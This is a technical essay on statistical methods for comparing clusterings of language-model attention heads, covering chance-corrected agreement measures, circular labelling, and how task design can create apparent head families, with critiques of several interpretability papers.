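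Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, examine how to correct such measures for chance. The AMI uses the same shuffling as the ARI:

$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I-E[I]}{\tfrac12(H_1+H_2)-E[I]}$$

Jaccard overlap, which researchers also use to compare lists of top heads, can compare individual groups. An analyst typically matches each group to the one it overlaps most in the other grouping, then averages the results. This shows which families recur, but choosing the best match raises the score. When two groupings each divide 20 heads into four families of five, at least two heads from any family must share a family in the other grouping, so the best-match overlap can never be below 2/8, or 0.25. Random groupings of this kind average 0.31.

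### A hundred heads, eighty of them inactive

Suppose two groupings of 100 heads both put the same 80 in an inactive group. Each divides the other 20 into four families of five, and the two sets of families overlap as follows.

| | Family 1, second grouping | Family 2 | Family 3 | Family 4 | Inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1, first grouping | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Family 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
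| Family 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Family 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 80 | 100 |

There are 4,950 pairs of heads. The inactive group contains 3,160 of them and each family contains 10, so $S_1=S_2=3{,}200$. The groupings agree on all the inactive pairs but on only one pair in each family, so $S_{12}=3{,}164$. Shuffling would give $3{,}200^2/4{,}950=2{,}068.7$ on average, and therefore

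$$\mathrm{ARI}_{\text{all}}=\frac{3{,}164-2{,}068.7}{3{,}200-2{,}068.7}=0.97.$$

Among the 20 active heads there are 190 pairs. Each grouping puts 40 of them together, and only 4 are together in both, compared with $40^2/190=8.42$ expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{ARI}_{\text{active}}=\frac{4-8.42}{40-8.42}=-0.14$$

Two groupings into four families of five cannot score lower, because every family must share at least two heads with some family in the other grouping. So an ARI of 0.97 describes two groupings whose families differ as much as possible. The table gives the other measures for the same example.

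| Measure | All 100 heads | 20 active heads |
|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| ARI | 0.97 | −0.14 |
| NMI | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| AMI | 0.62 | −0.23 |
| Mean best-match Jaccard | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Warrens and van der Hoef show that the ARI behaves this way because it is a weighted average of scores for the individual groups. Each group's weight is the number of pairs it contains, which grows roughly with the square of its size, so the inactive group here has 98.75 per cent of the weight. In their example, 56 objects form two groups of 20 and two of 8. The ARI is 0.90 when two groupings agree perfectly on the large groups and mix the small ones evenly, but only 0.36 when they agree on the small groups and mix the large ones.

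The imbalance is greater in real models. If a clustering put Tan and colleagues' 407 replaceable heads in one group, that group would carry at least 99 per cent of the weight, however the clustering divided the model's other 41 heads.

AMI gives large groups less weight than ARI does. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, show that the two belong to one family of measures, which differ in the power to which they raise the counts. They recommend ARI when the reference grouping has large groups of equal size, and AMI when the sizes are uneven and some groups are small. By that rule AMI suits most clusterings of heads better, but it does not solve the problem here. About 98 per cent of the mutual information in the example comes from knowing which heads are inactive, so an AMI of 0.62 gives almost no information about the families.

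Researchers should report the agreement between two groupings for active heads only. They should use the scores to decide which heads are active before comparing the groupings, and give a separate number for how well the groupings match on which heads are active. If they differ, it is best to include every head that is active in either one, because including only the heads active in both would hide the disagreement.

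Warrens and van der Hoef also recommend reporting a score for each group. A simple version is the share of pairs of heads in a family that the other grouping keeps together. In the example, this is 1 pair in 10 for every family, which makes the disagreement obvious without correcting for chance.

### Which random groupings count as chance

The ARI's chance level assumes that random groupings have the same group sizes as the groupings being compared. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, point out that few clustering methods fix group sizes. For example, k-means fixes only the number of groups. When they ran it 400 times on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, almost every run produced a different set of sizes.

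They derive two alternatives. One draws at random from all groupings with a given number of groups, and the other from all possible groupings. They also distinguish two-sided comparisons, in which both groupings are random, from one-sided ones, in which a reference such as a set of known labels stays fixed. With a fixed number of groups, a random grouping puts any given pair together with a probability of about $1/k$ if there are many heads. For $k_1$ and $k_2$ groups, the expected Rand index in a two-sided comparison is therefore about

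$$E[R]\approx\frac{1}{k_1k_2}+\left(1-\frac{1}{k_1}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{k_2}\right).$$

The choice of ARI version can reverse a conclusion. Gates and Ahn examined 35 studies of gene activity in cancer, in which hierarchical clustering with average linkage had to recover known types of tissue sample. In seven of them, the clustering did better than chance by the usual ARI but worse than chance by the one-sided version with a fixed number of groups. In three, the reverse was true. Some of these disagreements occurred even though the usual ARI was above 0.4.

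In the 100-head example, the alternative baselines change the scores but not the conclusion. With only the number of groups fixed, the score among the active heads is −0.01 for a two-sided comparison and −0.07 for a one-sided one. Over all heads, the scores are 0.95 and 0.98. Large random groupings of this kind nearly always have groups of similar size, so under this baseline, an 80-head group in both groupings counts as a departure from chance by itself.

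Gates and Ahn advise choosing a random model that holds fixed what the clustering method holds fixed. For k-means, or a tree cut into a set number of groups, the random model should fix the number of groups. HDBSCAN and Louvain fix neither the number of groups nor their sizes. Drawing from all possible groupings imitates these two methods poorly, because most such groupings contain many tiny groups. The practical approach is to report the usual ARI on active heads, state the random model, and check whether a more suitable one changes the result.

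Each of these baselines compares the groupings with random labels. None estimates how well two clusterings would agree if the heads formed a continuous spread, even though they can agree perfectly in that case. In the evenly spaced model A, for example, k-means finds the same two groups every time if it keeps the best of many starts, so the ARI between runs is 1.

### What to compare a grouping with

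The meaning of a high score depends on where the second grouping came from.

| Second grouping | What high agreement on active heads supports |
|---|---|
| Same scores, another clustering seed | The algorithm settles on one answer |
| Same tasks, other prompts | The families do not depend on particular prompts |
| Another trained model | The families are not peculiar to one training run |
| Published labels | The groups match functions that other researchers found |
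| Predefined task categories | The heads divide along the lines the researcher expected |

Rerunning the algorithm with another seed is the weakest test, because every run uses the same scores. For instance, the mean ARI of 0.84 between Wang's Louvain partitions measures how consistently the algorithm divides one fixed network. Low agreement is more informative than high agreement here, because families that change with the seed cannot support claims about individual heads.

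Comparing prompts tests more, provided the second set words the same tasks differently, because the families could otherwise depend on one template.

Neuroscientists use a related test when they ask whether neurons fall into distinct types. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (Nellen, Turishcheva et al., 2025) studies networks that predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to images. Each neuron has its own vector of weights in the network, and researchers cluster these vectors. Training the network again from another seed gives new vectors for the same neurons, so researchers can compare the two clusterings using the ARI. In earlier work, ARI values were too low to support a claim of distinct cell types.

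Nellen and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls the vectors into clusters. They reasoned that if distinct types exist, this should improve the predictions, the structure of the vectors or the agreement between seeds. Agreement rose, and the predictions stayed about as good. This is some evidence for types, but weaker than agreement that appears without the extra term, because training that rewards clusters could also lead different runs to divide a continuous spread of vectors in the same places.

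That method relies on having the same neurons in every run. Attention heads don't correspond in this way across models trained from different seeds, because head 5 in one model's third layer need not have the same role as head 5 in another's. The ARI between two such models' groupings is therefore undefined unless the analyst first matches their heads. If the matching uses the role profiles that formed the groups, it will create some of the agreement. Fine-tuned copies of one model are easier to compare, since they inherit its heads. For separately trained models, the analyst can compare the average profile of each family, which shows whether similar families exist but not whether they contain equivalent heads.

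Published labels are a strong test of a clustering when they rest on different evidence. Wang's communities come only from the weights of GPT-2 small, while the labels for induction and name-mover heads come from the heads' behaviour on prompts. All five induction heads fall in one community. If they had been placed at random among the 133 heads in the network, this would happen about once in 440 tries, so it is unlikely to be luck. The calculation ignores depth, which could also group the heads together, though depth alone is not an obvious explanation because every community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers. Shuffling the labels only among heads in the same layer would be a stricter test.

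Most heads have no published label. The comparison should leave these heads out, because grouping them as "other" would recreate the problem of the 80 inactive heads. Few heads then remain, so a modest ARI can arise by chance. To check for this, an analyst can shuffle the labels a few thousand times and count how often the shuffled labels score at least as high as the real ones.

Predefined categories, such as memory, language and reasoning, raise another problem because they classify tasks rather than heads. One option is to cluster the tasks by the heads they use and compare those clusters with the categories. Researchers have found an ARI near zero between communities of skills and cognitive categories, but such low agreement does not show that the model lacks families, since it may be organised in another way. The other option is to give each head the category of the task on which it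 scores highest, but this is usually circular.

### Labels taken from the same scores

The comparison is circular when a researcher labels each head by its highest-scoring role, clusters the heads using the same scores, and reports that the clusters match the labels. In Model A, heads 1 to 3 score highest on attending to the previous token and heads 4 to 6 on induction, and k-means splits them into the same two groups. The ARI is 1, even though the scores change by equal steps from one head to the next, with no wider gap between heads 3 and 4.

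Pure noise can also produce agreement. Suppose 1,000 heads have random, normally distributed scores on three roles, and the analyst subtracts each head's mean. The profiles then form a round cloud in a plane. Labelling heads by their highest role cuts the cloud into three equal wedges that meet at the centre. k-means with three groups also cuts it into three nearly equal wedges, but these can point in any direction. If each k-means wedge shares a fraction $p$ of its heads with one labelled wedge and the rest with a neighbouring one, then

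$$\mathrm{ARI}\approx\frac{3\left[p^2+(1-p)^2\right]-1}{2}.$$

The ARI is 1 when the wedges line up ($p=1$), falls to 0.25 when they are as far out of line as possible ($p=0.5$), and averages 0.5 over all directions. Any of these values would look highly significant in a test that shuffles the labels, because shuffling breaks the link between labels and scores that caused the agreement.

Taking the labels from one half of the prompts and the clusters from the other removes agreement caused by noise. It does not help with model A, whose evenly spaced scores could be perfectly repeatable. A useful comparison needs labels based on a different kind of measurement from the clusters. For example, a researcher could cluster heads by what ablating them does and label them by where they attend. These two kinds of score can disagree, as their comparison showed, so high agreement would be informative.

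### Two attention profiles in 17 models

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, from September 2026, compares groupings in a nearly circular way and states plainly that the comparison proves little. Each head's profile starts from the attention that the last position in the prompt gives to each of the seven visible symbols, in eight patterns such as AAABAAA. The researchers scaled the values for each pattern to add up to 1, then subtracted each position's average over the patterns. The resulting 56 numbers show how the head's attention shifts from one pattern to another.

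The researchers averaged the profiles within each of the two larger groups from Llama 3.1 70B to make a "repetition" template and a "novelty" template. They applied these templates to 17 models, including Llama 3.1 70B, and called a head a carrier of a template if its profile had a correlation of at least 0.5 with that template. They also clustered the top 20 heads of each model without using the templates.

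For each model, they compared the carriers among the top 20 heads with the cluster that overlapped them most. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.745 for repetition and 0.742 for novelty. For each profile, the two sets were identical in only 4 of the 17 models.

These overlaps are well above chance. On average, about nine of the top 20 heads carried the novelty template, and two random sets of nine would share about four heads, for an overlap of about 0.29. The overlap is 0.80 if two sets of nine share eight heads and 0.64 if they share seven. An average of 0.74 means that each set has one or two heads that the other lacks.

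The carriers and the clusters come from the same 56 numbers, and both depend on a correlation of 0.5. Heads that resemble the same template usually resemble one another, so clustering tends to group them even if no gap separates them from the other heads. According to the paper, best matches chosen after the fact measure agreement between sets but do not independently validate the groups.

The templates may not mark two separate families. Across the heads of Llama 3.1 70B, resemblance to one template correlated at −0.83 with resemblance to the other. We would expect this if many heads lay along a single line from repetition to novelty, as the heads in model A do between their two roles.

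The recurrence of the profiles is somewhat better evidence, because the templates were not used to form the clusters in the other 16 models. In all 17 models, the researchers found that one of the three largest clusters had an average profile matching the novelty template, and in 13 they found one matching the repetition template. However, the novelty profile is so common that almost any 20 heads from these models would include several examples. About 17.5 per cent of all heads match the repetition template, so a random 20 would include three or four on average. A fairer baseline would come from clustering random sets of 20 heads from each model and counting how often the same profiles appear.

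The researchers measured attention only on patterns of English words with multiple-choice answers, but they also built versions with German words and with symbols. Without choosing new templates, they could select the carriers once, using the English prompts, then cluster the heads again using the German prompts and measure the overlap between the two groupings. High agreement would show that the groups stay similar when the vocabulary changes, though both groupings would still describe only where the heads attend.

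## How the choice of tasks can create the families

The choice of tasks can determine which families a clustering finds, as an invented example with four heads shows. Their model carries out two unrelated operations, and each head scores 1 for each operation it performs and 0 for each it does not. Head A performs both, B only the first, C only the second and D neither. With one task for each operation, their role profiles are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the corners of a square.

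These heads divide naturally into pairs in two ways. Putting A with B and C with D (AB/CD) groups them by the first operation, and AC/BD groups them by the second. With Euclidean distance, both divisions have a silhouette score of 0.17. The scores should be low and equal, because the operations are unrelated and neither matters more than the other.

Now suppose the researcher tests the first operation with $m$ tasks and the second with one. Heads that differ only in the first operation are now $\sqrt{m}$ apart, while heads that differ only in the second are still 1 apart. In the AB/CD grouping, head A is at distance 1 from B, $\sqrt{m}$ from C and $\sqrt{m+1}$ from D. The silhouette, which is the same for all four heads, is

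$$s = 1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{m+1}}.$$

| Tasks for the first operation | Tasks for the second | Silhouette of AB/CD | Silhouette of AC/BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.46 | −0.13 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.68 | −0.31 |
| 1 | 9 | −0.31 | 0.68 |

Two researchers could study the same model, measure every score without error, and still report different families. One with nine tasks for the first operation would report AB and CD, and one with nine tasks for the second would report AC and BD. The two groupings have an ARI of −0.5, the lowest possible value for four heads in two pairs.

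Scaling each task to the same variance does not help, because the repeated operation still gets nine times the weight of the other. Averaging the nine tasks into a single role brings the silhouette back to 0.17, but the researcher must first know that the nine tasks test one operation. Here the nine rows of the matrix are identical, which makes the repetition obvious. In a real set of tasks the rows would only correlate, and they might do so because two different operations rely on the same heads. Averaging the rows would then hide the fact that two operations share those heads.

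Leaving an operation out has an even stronger effect. If every task tests only the first operation, A and B have identical profiles, as do C and D. The silhouette of AB/CD is then 1, the maximum, even though this battery is the least complete.

### Other ways a battery can produce families

Tasks that require different operations can still share an answer format. Suppose eight roles each depend on a separate operation, and the researcher tests four with multiple-choice questions and four with open questions. Each head's score on a role is the sum of what it contributes to that operation and what it contributes to handling the format. If these contributions are independent across heads, with variances of 1 and $v$, then two roles that share a format correlate at

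$$\frac{v}{1+v},$$

and two roles with different formats do not correlate at all. When format matters as much as content, the correlation within each format is 0.5. If the multiple-choice questions happen to be the ones about reasoning, the heads that compare answer options will look like a reasoning family.

Prompt length and task difficulty can have the same effect. A head that retrieves information from far back in the text may score well on every role tested with long prompts. If the model barely gets the answers right on some tasks, ablating almost any head may cause errors, and those tasks will seem to depend on the same heads. If the model always fails on other tasks, their rows in a matrix based on accuracy will be nearly all zeros and so look alike.

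Researchers can also make roles look similar through how they label the tasks. Suppose each role's score is an average over the ten tasks that carry its label, and two roles share five of those tasks. Even if heads' scores on the individual tasks are uncorrelated, the two roles' scores will correlate at 0.5 across heads. This correlation depends only on how many tasks the researchers gave both labels.

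Order matters when the roles are steps in a chain of reasoning. A model usually has to find the relevant facts before it calculates, and calculate before it picks an answer. If the prompt for each step includes the earlier steps and their answers, the prompt for picking an answer is always longer than the prompt for finding a fact. A head that is sensitive to the amount of preceding text could then look as if it specializes in picking answers.

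Selecting heads by role before clustering removes heads that would have filled the gaps between families, as in the earlier example with two roles. The effect is weaker with more roles but does not disappear. *Cognitive Mirrors* lists between 59 and 142 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B as important for each of eight functions. Eight unrelated lists of these sizes would together include about 58 per cent of all heads. Two thirds of those heads would be on only one list, and so would look like specialists by chance.

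Finally, a battery may have too few roles to reveal a family that exists. With $R$ roles that each give a yes-or-no score, a clustering can distinguish at most $2^R$ kinds of head. Heads that differ only in an untested operation will appear identical, and adding tasks for operations already covered won't separate them.

### Eight functions in *Cognitive Mirrors*

*Cognitive Mirrors* (NeurIPS 2025) claims that attention heads cluster by cognitive function. The researchers took 750 questions from five collections of reasoning problems and asked GPT-4o to divide each into smaller questions, or steps, that each required just one of eight functions. They call four of the functions low-level (retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding and syntactic understanding) and four higher-order (mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making). Human annotators checked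 the steps and their labels, which left 570 questions with 3,402 steps.

The researchers gave six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families each step, along with the original question and the earlier steps and answers. Another language model picked the most important tokens in each answer, up to five, and the researchers averaged every head's output over those tokens. They then trained a classifier to predict the function label.

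This classifier reads all the heads at once, whereas a standard probe reads one. It compresses each head's features to 64 numbers, joins them into a single list and passes that list through a layer of 512 units to eight outputs, one per function. On test data it chose the right label 75 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Head $h$'s score for function $c$ is

$$I_h^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial x_h}\cdot x_h\right],$$

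where $x_h$ is the head's features and $\hat{y}_c$ is the classifier's output for that function. The score measures how much the classifier relies on the head, and the researchers tested the language model's own reliance separately by switching off high-scoring heads.

To support the clustering claim, the researchers ranked each head's scores across the eight functions and plotted the ranks with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the profiles vary most. In the plots for three models, the heads for logical reasoning, inference and decision-making lie close together. The mathematics heads cluster separately in Llama and Qwen but lie next to the reasoning heads in Yi. The lower-level functions show what the paper calls moderate clustering. The researchers conclude that the models may have a modular architecture like that of the human brain.

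A plot is weak evidence for this. The appendices give heat maps, the number of heads for each function, details of the classifier and annotation, and a comparison of different answer tokens, but no clustering score or null model. The researchers answered in the conference's checklist that their experiments did not need significance tests.

Even pure noise would produce some grouping in such a plot. The ranks from 1 to 8 have a mean of 4.5, so a head's top rank is 3.5 away from the mean and its other seven ranks average 0.5 on the other side. The squared deviations add up to 42. If the scores are random, two heads with the same top function have an expected rank correlation of

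$$\frac{3.5^2 + 7 \times 0.5^2}{42} = \frac{1}{3},$$

compared with −0.05 for two heads with different top functions. Colouring each head by its top function would therefore make heads of the same colour lie somewhat closer together, although no families exist. Noise would not, however, keep placing the three reasoning functions near one another. Ranking would not do so either, because it pushes the functions apart, as subtracting each head's mean does. That part of the pattern needs another explanation, and the design of the study suggests several.

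The wording of the labels can create a family. The instructions to GPT-4o describe inference as drawing conclusions from existing information by following logical rules, and logical reasoning as drawing conclusions from premises by following established rules of logic. These descriptions are so similar that GPT-4o and the annotators are unlikely to have applied the two labels consistently to different kinds of step. If the same heads score highly for both, it is probably because both labels describe the same function.

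The order of the steps can also create families. In one example from the paper, a question about the price of a newspaper subscription begins with two retrieval steps and ends with two calculations. In another, two steps of knowledge recall come before a decision. The conference slides for *Cognitive Mirrors* show a percentage problem that goes from recall to semantic understanding to mathematics to a decision. Decisions come last because they depend on everything before them, so the model always makes them after a longer prompt that contains more earlier answers. The researchers note that some steps in their questions don't depend on each other and could come in either order. Swapping those steps would be an easy way to find out how much of a head's score comes from the step's position.

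The answers also differ between functions. In the subscription example, the answer to a calculation is the single token "36", while the answer to a retrieval step in another example repeats a whole sentence from the question. The classifier uses each head's output on those answer tokens, so it could identify many mathematics steps from any head whose output differs between numbers and words, whether or not that head helps with the calculation.

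The classifier's input features also affect how similar heads appear. Before training the classifier, the researchers added each layer's average output to the features of every head in that layer, because earlier work suggested that functions vary with depth. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer, so the classifier receives each layer's average 32 times. If the function can be predicted from that average, all 32 heads can be credited with it, including heads whose own outputs contain no information about it. Their profiles will then look alike, and a family may reflect little more than which layer its heads are in. The paper reports that retrieval heads are concentrated in the middle layers and mathematics heads in higher ones. This may well be true, but the added averages would exaggerate it.

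Using one classifier for all eight functions also makes them compete, because the corrections to the eight outputs during training always add up to zero. The classifier therefore learns only what distinguishes one function from the others. A head gets no credit if every function needs it equally and its output is the same for all of them. This makes the method suited to finding differences between functions, but it will tend to miss a core of heads that they all share.

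A follow-up by members of the same team, *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, addresses some of these problems. It trains a separate probe for every head and function, which removes the direct competition between outputs. It also compares the wording and length of the questions across its eight functions and finds wide, overlapping distributions. This is reassuring, but a classifier can combine many small differences in wording that word clouds and length comparisons would not reveal. A stricter check would be to train a classifier on the text of the questions alone. If it predicted the labels nearly as well as the probes do, a head's high accuracy would be weak evidence of its function.

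In the follow-up, including the layer averages also greatly changed which heads counted as mathematical. The researchers selected mathematics heads in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, with and without the averages, and then masked them. Without the averages, 85 per cent of the mathematics answers stayed essentially the same, compared with 93 per cent after masking random heads. With the averages, only 2 per cent stayed the same, compared with 88 per cent for random heads. The averages carry information about depth, which may have helped the researchers find the right heads. It may also have concentrated the selection in a few layers, where masking many heads together does more general damage than masking the same number throughout the model.

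In the same paper, the maps of important heads changed noticeably when the researchers removed the main question or the earlier steps from the prompt. They took this as a reason to include the context, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the maps depend only on the function.

*Cognitive Mirrors* lists several limitations. Its eight predefined functions may not cover everything a model can do. Each step has one label, although it may involve several functions, and the analysis assumes that each head has one function, although a head may have several or its function may change with context. The paper adds that excluding steps the model answered wrongly could improve the classifier. The results are good evidence that head outputs carry information about the kind of step a model is answering. But the claim that the heads themselves fall into clusters rests on three plots whose pattern could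 come from similar labels, the order of the steps, or both.

### Communities of weight matrices

The effect of labels is easier to trace in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025), because its similarity measure can be written as one formula. The study looked for groups of "modules" in Llama 2 and two related chat models. Each module is a whole weight matrix, and each layer has seven: the query, key, value and output matrices of attention and three matrices of the multi-layer perceptron. A query matrix covers every head in its layer, so the study cannot show how individual heads group. But the same method could be applied to heads, and it would have the same problem with labels.

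The researchers took 53 cognitive skills, such as working memory, planning, reading and empathy, from the psychological literature and sorted them into four categories: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. They also collected 174 multiple-choice datasets. For up to 100 questions from each dataset, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to choose the skills needed to answer. This gives a skill-by-dataset table $S$, in which $S_{ij}$ is the number of questions in dataset $j$ for which ChatGPT chose skill $i$.

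A second table, $D$, relates datasets to modules. For each dataset, the researchers pruned the weights that mattered least for it. $D_{jk}$ is the fraction of module $k$'s weights that survived, multiplied by 1 minus the change in accuracy that the pruning caused. Multiplying the two tables gives a skill profile for every module:

$$B = SD.$$

The link between two modules is the product of their skill profiles, summed over skills. For all modules together, with a prime marking a table whose rows and columns have been swapped, this is

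$$P = B'B = (SD)'(SD) = D'(S'S)D.$$

The middle term, $S'S$, has one entry for every pair of datasets, and that entry is large when ChatGPT gave the two datasets the same skills. Written out for modules $k$ and $l$, the link is

$$P_{kl} = \sum_{j}\sum_{j'} D_{jk}\,(S'S)_{jj'}\,D_{j'l}.$$

ChatGPT's labels therefore affect the weight of every link in the network. Suppose one module matters only for dataset 1 and another only for dataset 2. If ChatGPT assigns ten questions in each dataset to the same single skill, the link between the modules is 10 × 10 = 100. If it assigns the two datasets to different skills, the link is zero, even though the language model is the same.

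Common labels also get more weight. A skill that ChatGPT assigns to 90 questions in each of two datasets adds 8,100 to the pair's entry in $S'S$, while one it assigns to 5 questions in each adds 25. General skills such as reasoning and problem-solving, which appear in many datasets, can therefore dominate the network. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that the skill table acts as a weighting factor, and that the blocks in the module network become weaker when the skills vary widely between datasets.

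Two controls would show how much the skill labels contribute to the communities. The first leaves out the labels and uses $D'D$, which links two modules only when the same datasets depend on both. The second shuffles the labels, giving each dataset the skill counts of another, which breaks the connection between skills and datasets but leaves the module data unchanged. If the communities look much the same in the original network and both controls, they come from the modules; otherwise they come at least partly from ChatGPT's labels.

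The researchers used the Louvain algorithm to find communities of modules and of skills. The links between skills are given by $S(DD')S'$, so they also depend on the labels. The researchers compared the skill communities with the four psychological categories. Across all three models, two pruning methods and several pruning levels, the ARI stayed between −0.05 and 0.08, close to chance. AMI gave a similar result.

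Bhandari and colleagues interpret this as a difference between language models and the human brain, where related skills tend to occupy the same regions. But two skills also become linked when ChatGPT assigns them to the same questions. A word problem may need reading, working memory and reasoning, which belong to three different categories. A set of such questions would link skills across categories even if the model handled each category with its own modules.

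The other main result has the opposite problem. Chi-square tests showed that the module communities had significantly different skill profiles, with p-values below 0.05 for every model and pruning method. However, Louvain had grouped the modules by links computed from skill profiles, so profiles should be similar within communities and different between them even if the labels were arbitrary. For fixed proportions, a chi-square statistic also grows in line with the total count, so labelling ten times as many questions can make a trivial difference highly significant. A more informative test would repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels and count how often the p-values were just as low.

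The communities also overlap heavily. The researchers calculated a participation coefficient for each module. The coefficient is 0 if all the module's links stay in its own community and 0.8 if they spread evenly over five communities. Most modules scored between 0.6 and 1.

The study's best evidence comes from an experiment that did not reuse the links to judge the communities. The researchers matched datasets to communities by their skills, then trained only the modules in the matching community. For comparison, they trained the same number of randomly chosen modules. Training the matching community changed the weights more but did not make the model more accurate, and training all the modules worked best. If the communities were specialised for those skills, we would expect them to have an advantage. The comparison is strict, since each random module was of the same type as the one it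 replaced and only one or two layers away, so it may have had a similar function. Even so, the result does not support the idea that skills have their own modules, and the researchers conclude that knowledge in these models is distributed.

### Twenty-two tasks in nine models

Researchers can also cluster the tasks in a battery directly, by which heads they use. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* does this for 22 tasks in nine models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The paper is mainly about the accuracy models lose when their weights are stored with fewer bits. The researchers recorded each head's activity on each task relative to that head's average over all tasks. They then grouped the tasks by the cosine between their activity patterns, which didn't require labeling the tasks in advance.

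The silhouette was highest for two groups, which separated formal tasks from the rest in the same way in every model. The researchers also report five groups, with silhouettes from 0.48 to 0.60, because this was the finest division that stayed stable across all nine models. They suggest that the groups reflect what the tasks demand rather than the tasks' labels.

A competing explanation is that the groups may reflect how the prompts are built. The tasks come from a benchmark called CORE, and the researchers ran them with a program modelled on nanochat, a small open-source system for training language models. *core eval*, a documentation page for nanochat's version of the test, describes three task formats. In multiple choice, the model compares several continuations of one text. In a schema task, it compares several texts with the same continuation. In a language-modelling task, it must produce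 the right continuation. The program also sets how many worked examples each task's prompt includes. The table shows the five groups with the benchmark's standard settings.

| Group | Tasks | Format | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Closing brackets, algorithms, invented operators, copying instructions, law-school logic | Language modelling, except multiple choice for logic | 10, except 3 for logic |
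| Short completion | COPA, OpenBookQA, LAMBADA, Winograd, WinoGrande | All three | 0 |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD, BoolQ, CoQA | Language modelling, except multiple choice for BoolQ | 10, except 0 for CoQA |
| Factual retrieval | Jeopardy, Wikidata questions | Language modelling | 10 |
| Multiple-choice selection | ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, PIQA | Multiple choice | 10 |

None of the tasks in the short-completion group has worked examples. The tasks otherwise have little in common. They include choosing a cause or effect, answering science questions, predicting the last word of a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. OpenBookQA, which is in this group, and ARC Easy, which is not, both consist of school-level multiple-choice science questions, so they should be in the same group if the tasks' demands explain the groups. The most obvious difference between them is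 that ARC Easy comes with ten worked examples. If the researchers recorded the heads on these standard prompts, the short-completion group may just contain the tasks whose prompts have no examples to imitate. Induction heads, for instance, would have much less to copy in those prompts.

Format and examples do not fully explain the groups, though. The law-school logic problems are multiple-choice questions but group with the formal tasks, as does identifying the language of a text, another multiple-choice task, in seven of the nine models. CommonsenseQA has the same format and number of examples as ARC, but it has seven different sets of partners across the nine models. BoolQ and SQuAD have different formats, but both require the model to read a passage. These cases favour an explanation based on what the tasks demand, or at least on some other feature of the text. The formal tasks contain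 many symbols and unusual strings, so heads that respond to rare tokens could also explain why those tasks group together.

The benchmark has two versions of HellaSwag that can help test these explanations. Their content is identical, but one includes ten worked examples and the other includes none. If both versions fell into the same group, the task's demands would be the better explanation. If the version without examples joined the short-completion group, the better explanation would be the number of examples.

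The groups are stable across nine models, so they are not a peculiarity of one model. But all nine received the same tasks, so any effect of the prompts would recur in every model. The agreement therefore doesn't rule out that the choice of tasks created the groups. The paper also notes that agreement means the models have similar relative patterns of activity, and that each model may use different heads to produce them.

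The main experiment in the same paper shows how easily differences between kinds of task can produce a correlation. The researchers reduced the number of bits and tested whether tasks whose pattern of head activity changed more also lost more accuracy. Across 198 pairs of a task and a model, the correlation was 0.38. It fell to 0.32 when they controlled for the category of task, to 0.17 when they controlled for the model, and to 0.05 when they controlled for both. Although the original correlation was highly significant, almost all of it came from differences between models and between categories. Without these controls, a study of head families that pools different kinds of tasks could easily find a similarly misleading correlation.

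### What similar tasks should share

A family can depend on the choice of tasks without being an artefact. If two tasks require the same operation, a model with specialised heads should use the same heads for both. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge fall into the same group in all nine models, as expected. A clustering that gave the same families for every battery of tasks would not be measuring function.

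Experiments on smaller models support this reply. In *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained seven models, such as BERT and GPT-2, on pairs of language tasks. For each task, they found the 30 per cent of heads that mattered most, then measured how much more performance fell when they removed those heads than when they removed the other task's heads. This difference, which they called the dissociation score, was lower for more similar tasks, as expected if similar tasks share heads.

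Format also seemed to matter a great deal at first. In the base version of BERT, the score averaged 12.7 per cent when one task used single sentences and the other used pairs of sentences, but only 3.0 per cent when both tasks had the same format. To separate format from content, the researchers changed one task from naming the topic of a news item to judging whether two items had the same topic.

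| Other task in the pair | Score with single news items | Score with pairs of news items |
|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence answer a question? (pairs of sentences) | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| Is a film review positive? (single sentences) | 3.5% | 4.1% |

Changing the format moved the score by about half a point, while changing the other task moved it by more than six. The difference between 12.7 and 3.0 per cent, which would otherwise have looked like an effect of format, apparently came from which tasks happened to have which format. The experiment tested only one aspect of format, the number of input sentences, so answer options, worked examples or length may still have an effect. Specialisation was much weaker when the researchers kept BERT's original weights and trained only the output layers, which suggests that training on the two tasks produced much of it. A general language model that has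 never trained on a particular pair of tasks may be different.

Still, this is the right kind of experiment, because it varies the format while keeping the subject matter nearly the same. A researcher studying attention heads could do this systematically. With four functions and three formats, for example, they would write one task for each of the twelve combinations and keep prompt length and difficulty as similar as possible. If retrieval heads exist, the three retrieval tasks should have similar rows in the matrix. If the rows for the four multiple-choice tasks are more alike than those for the retrieval tasks, the families reflect format.

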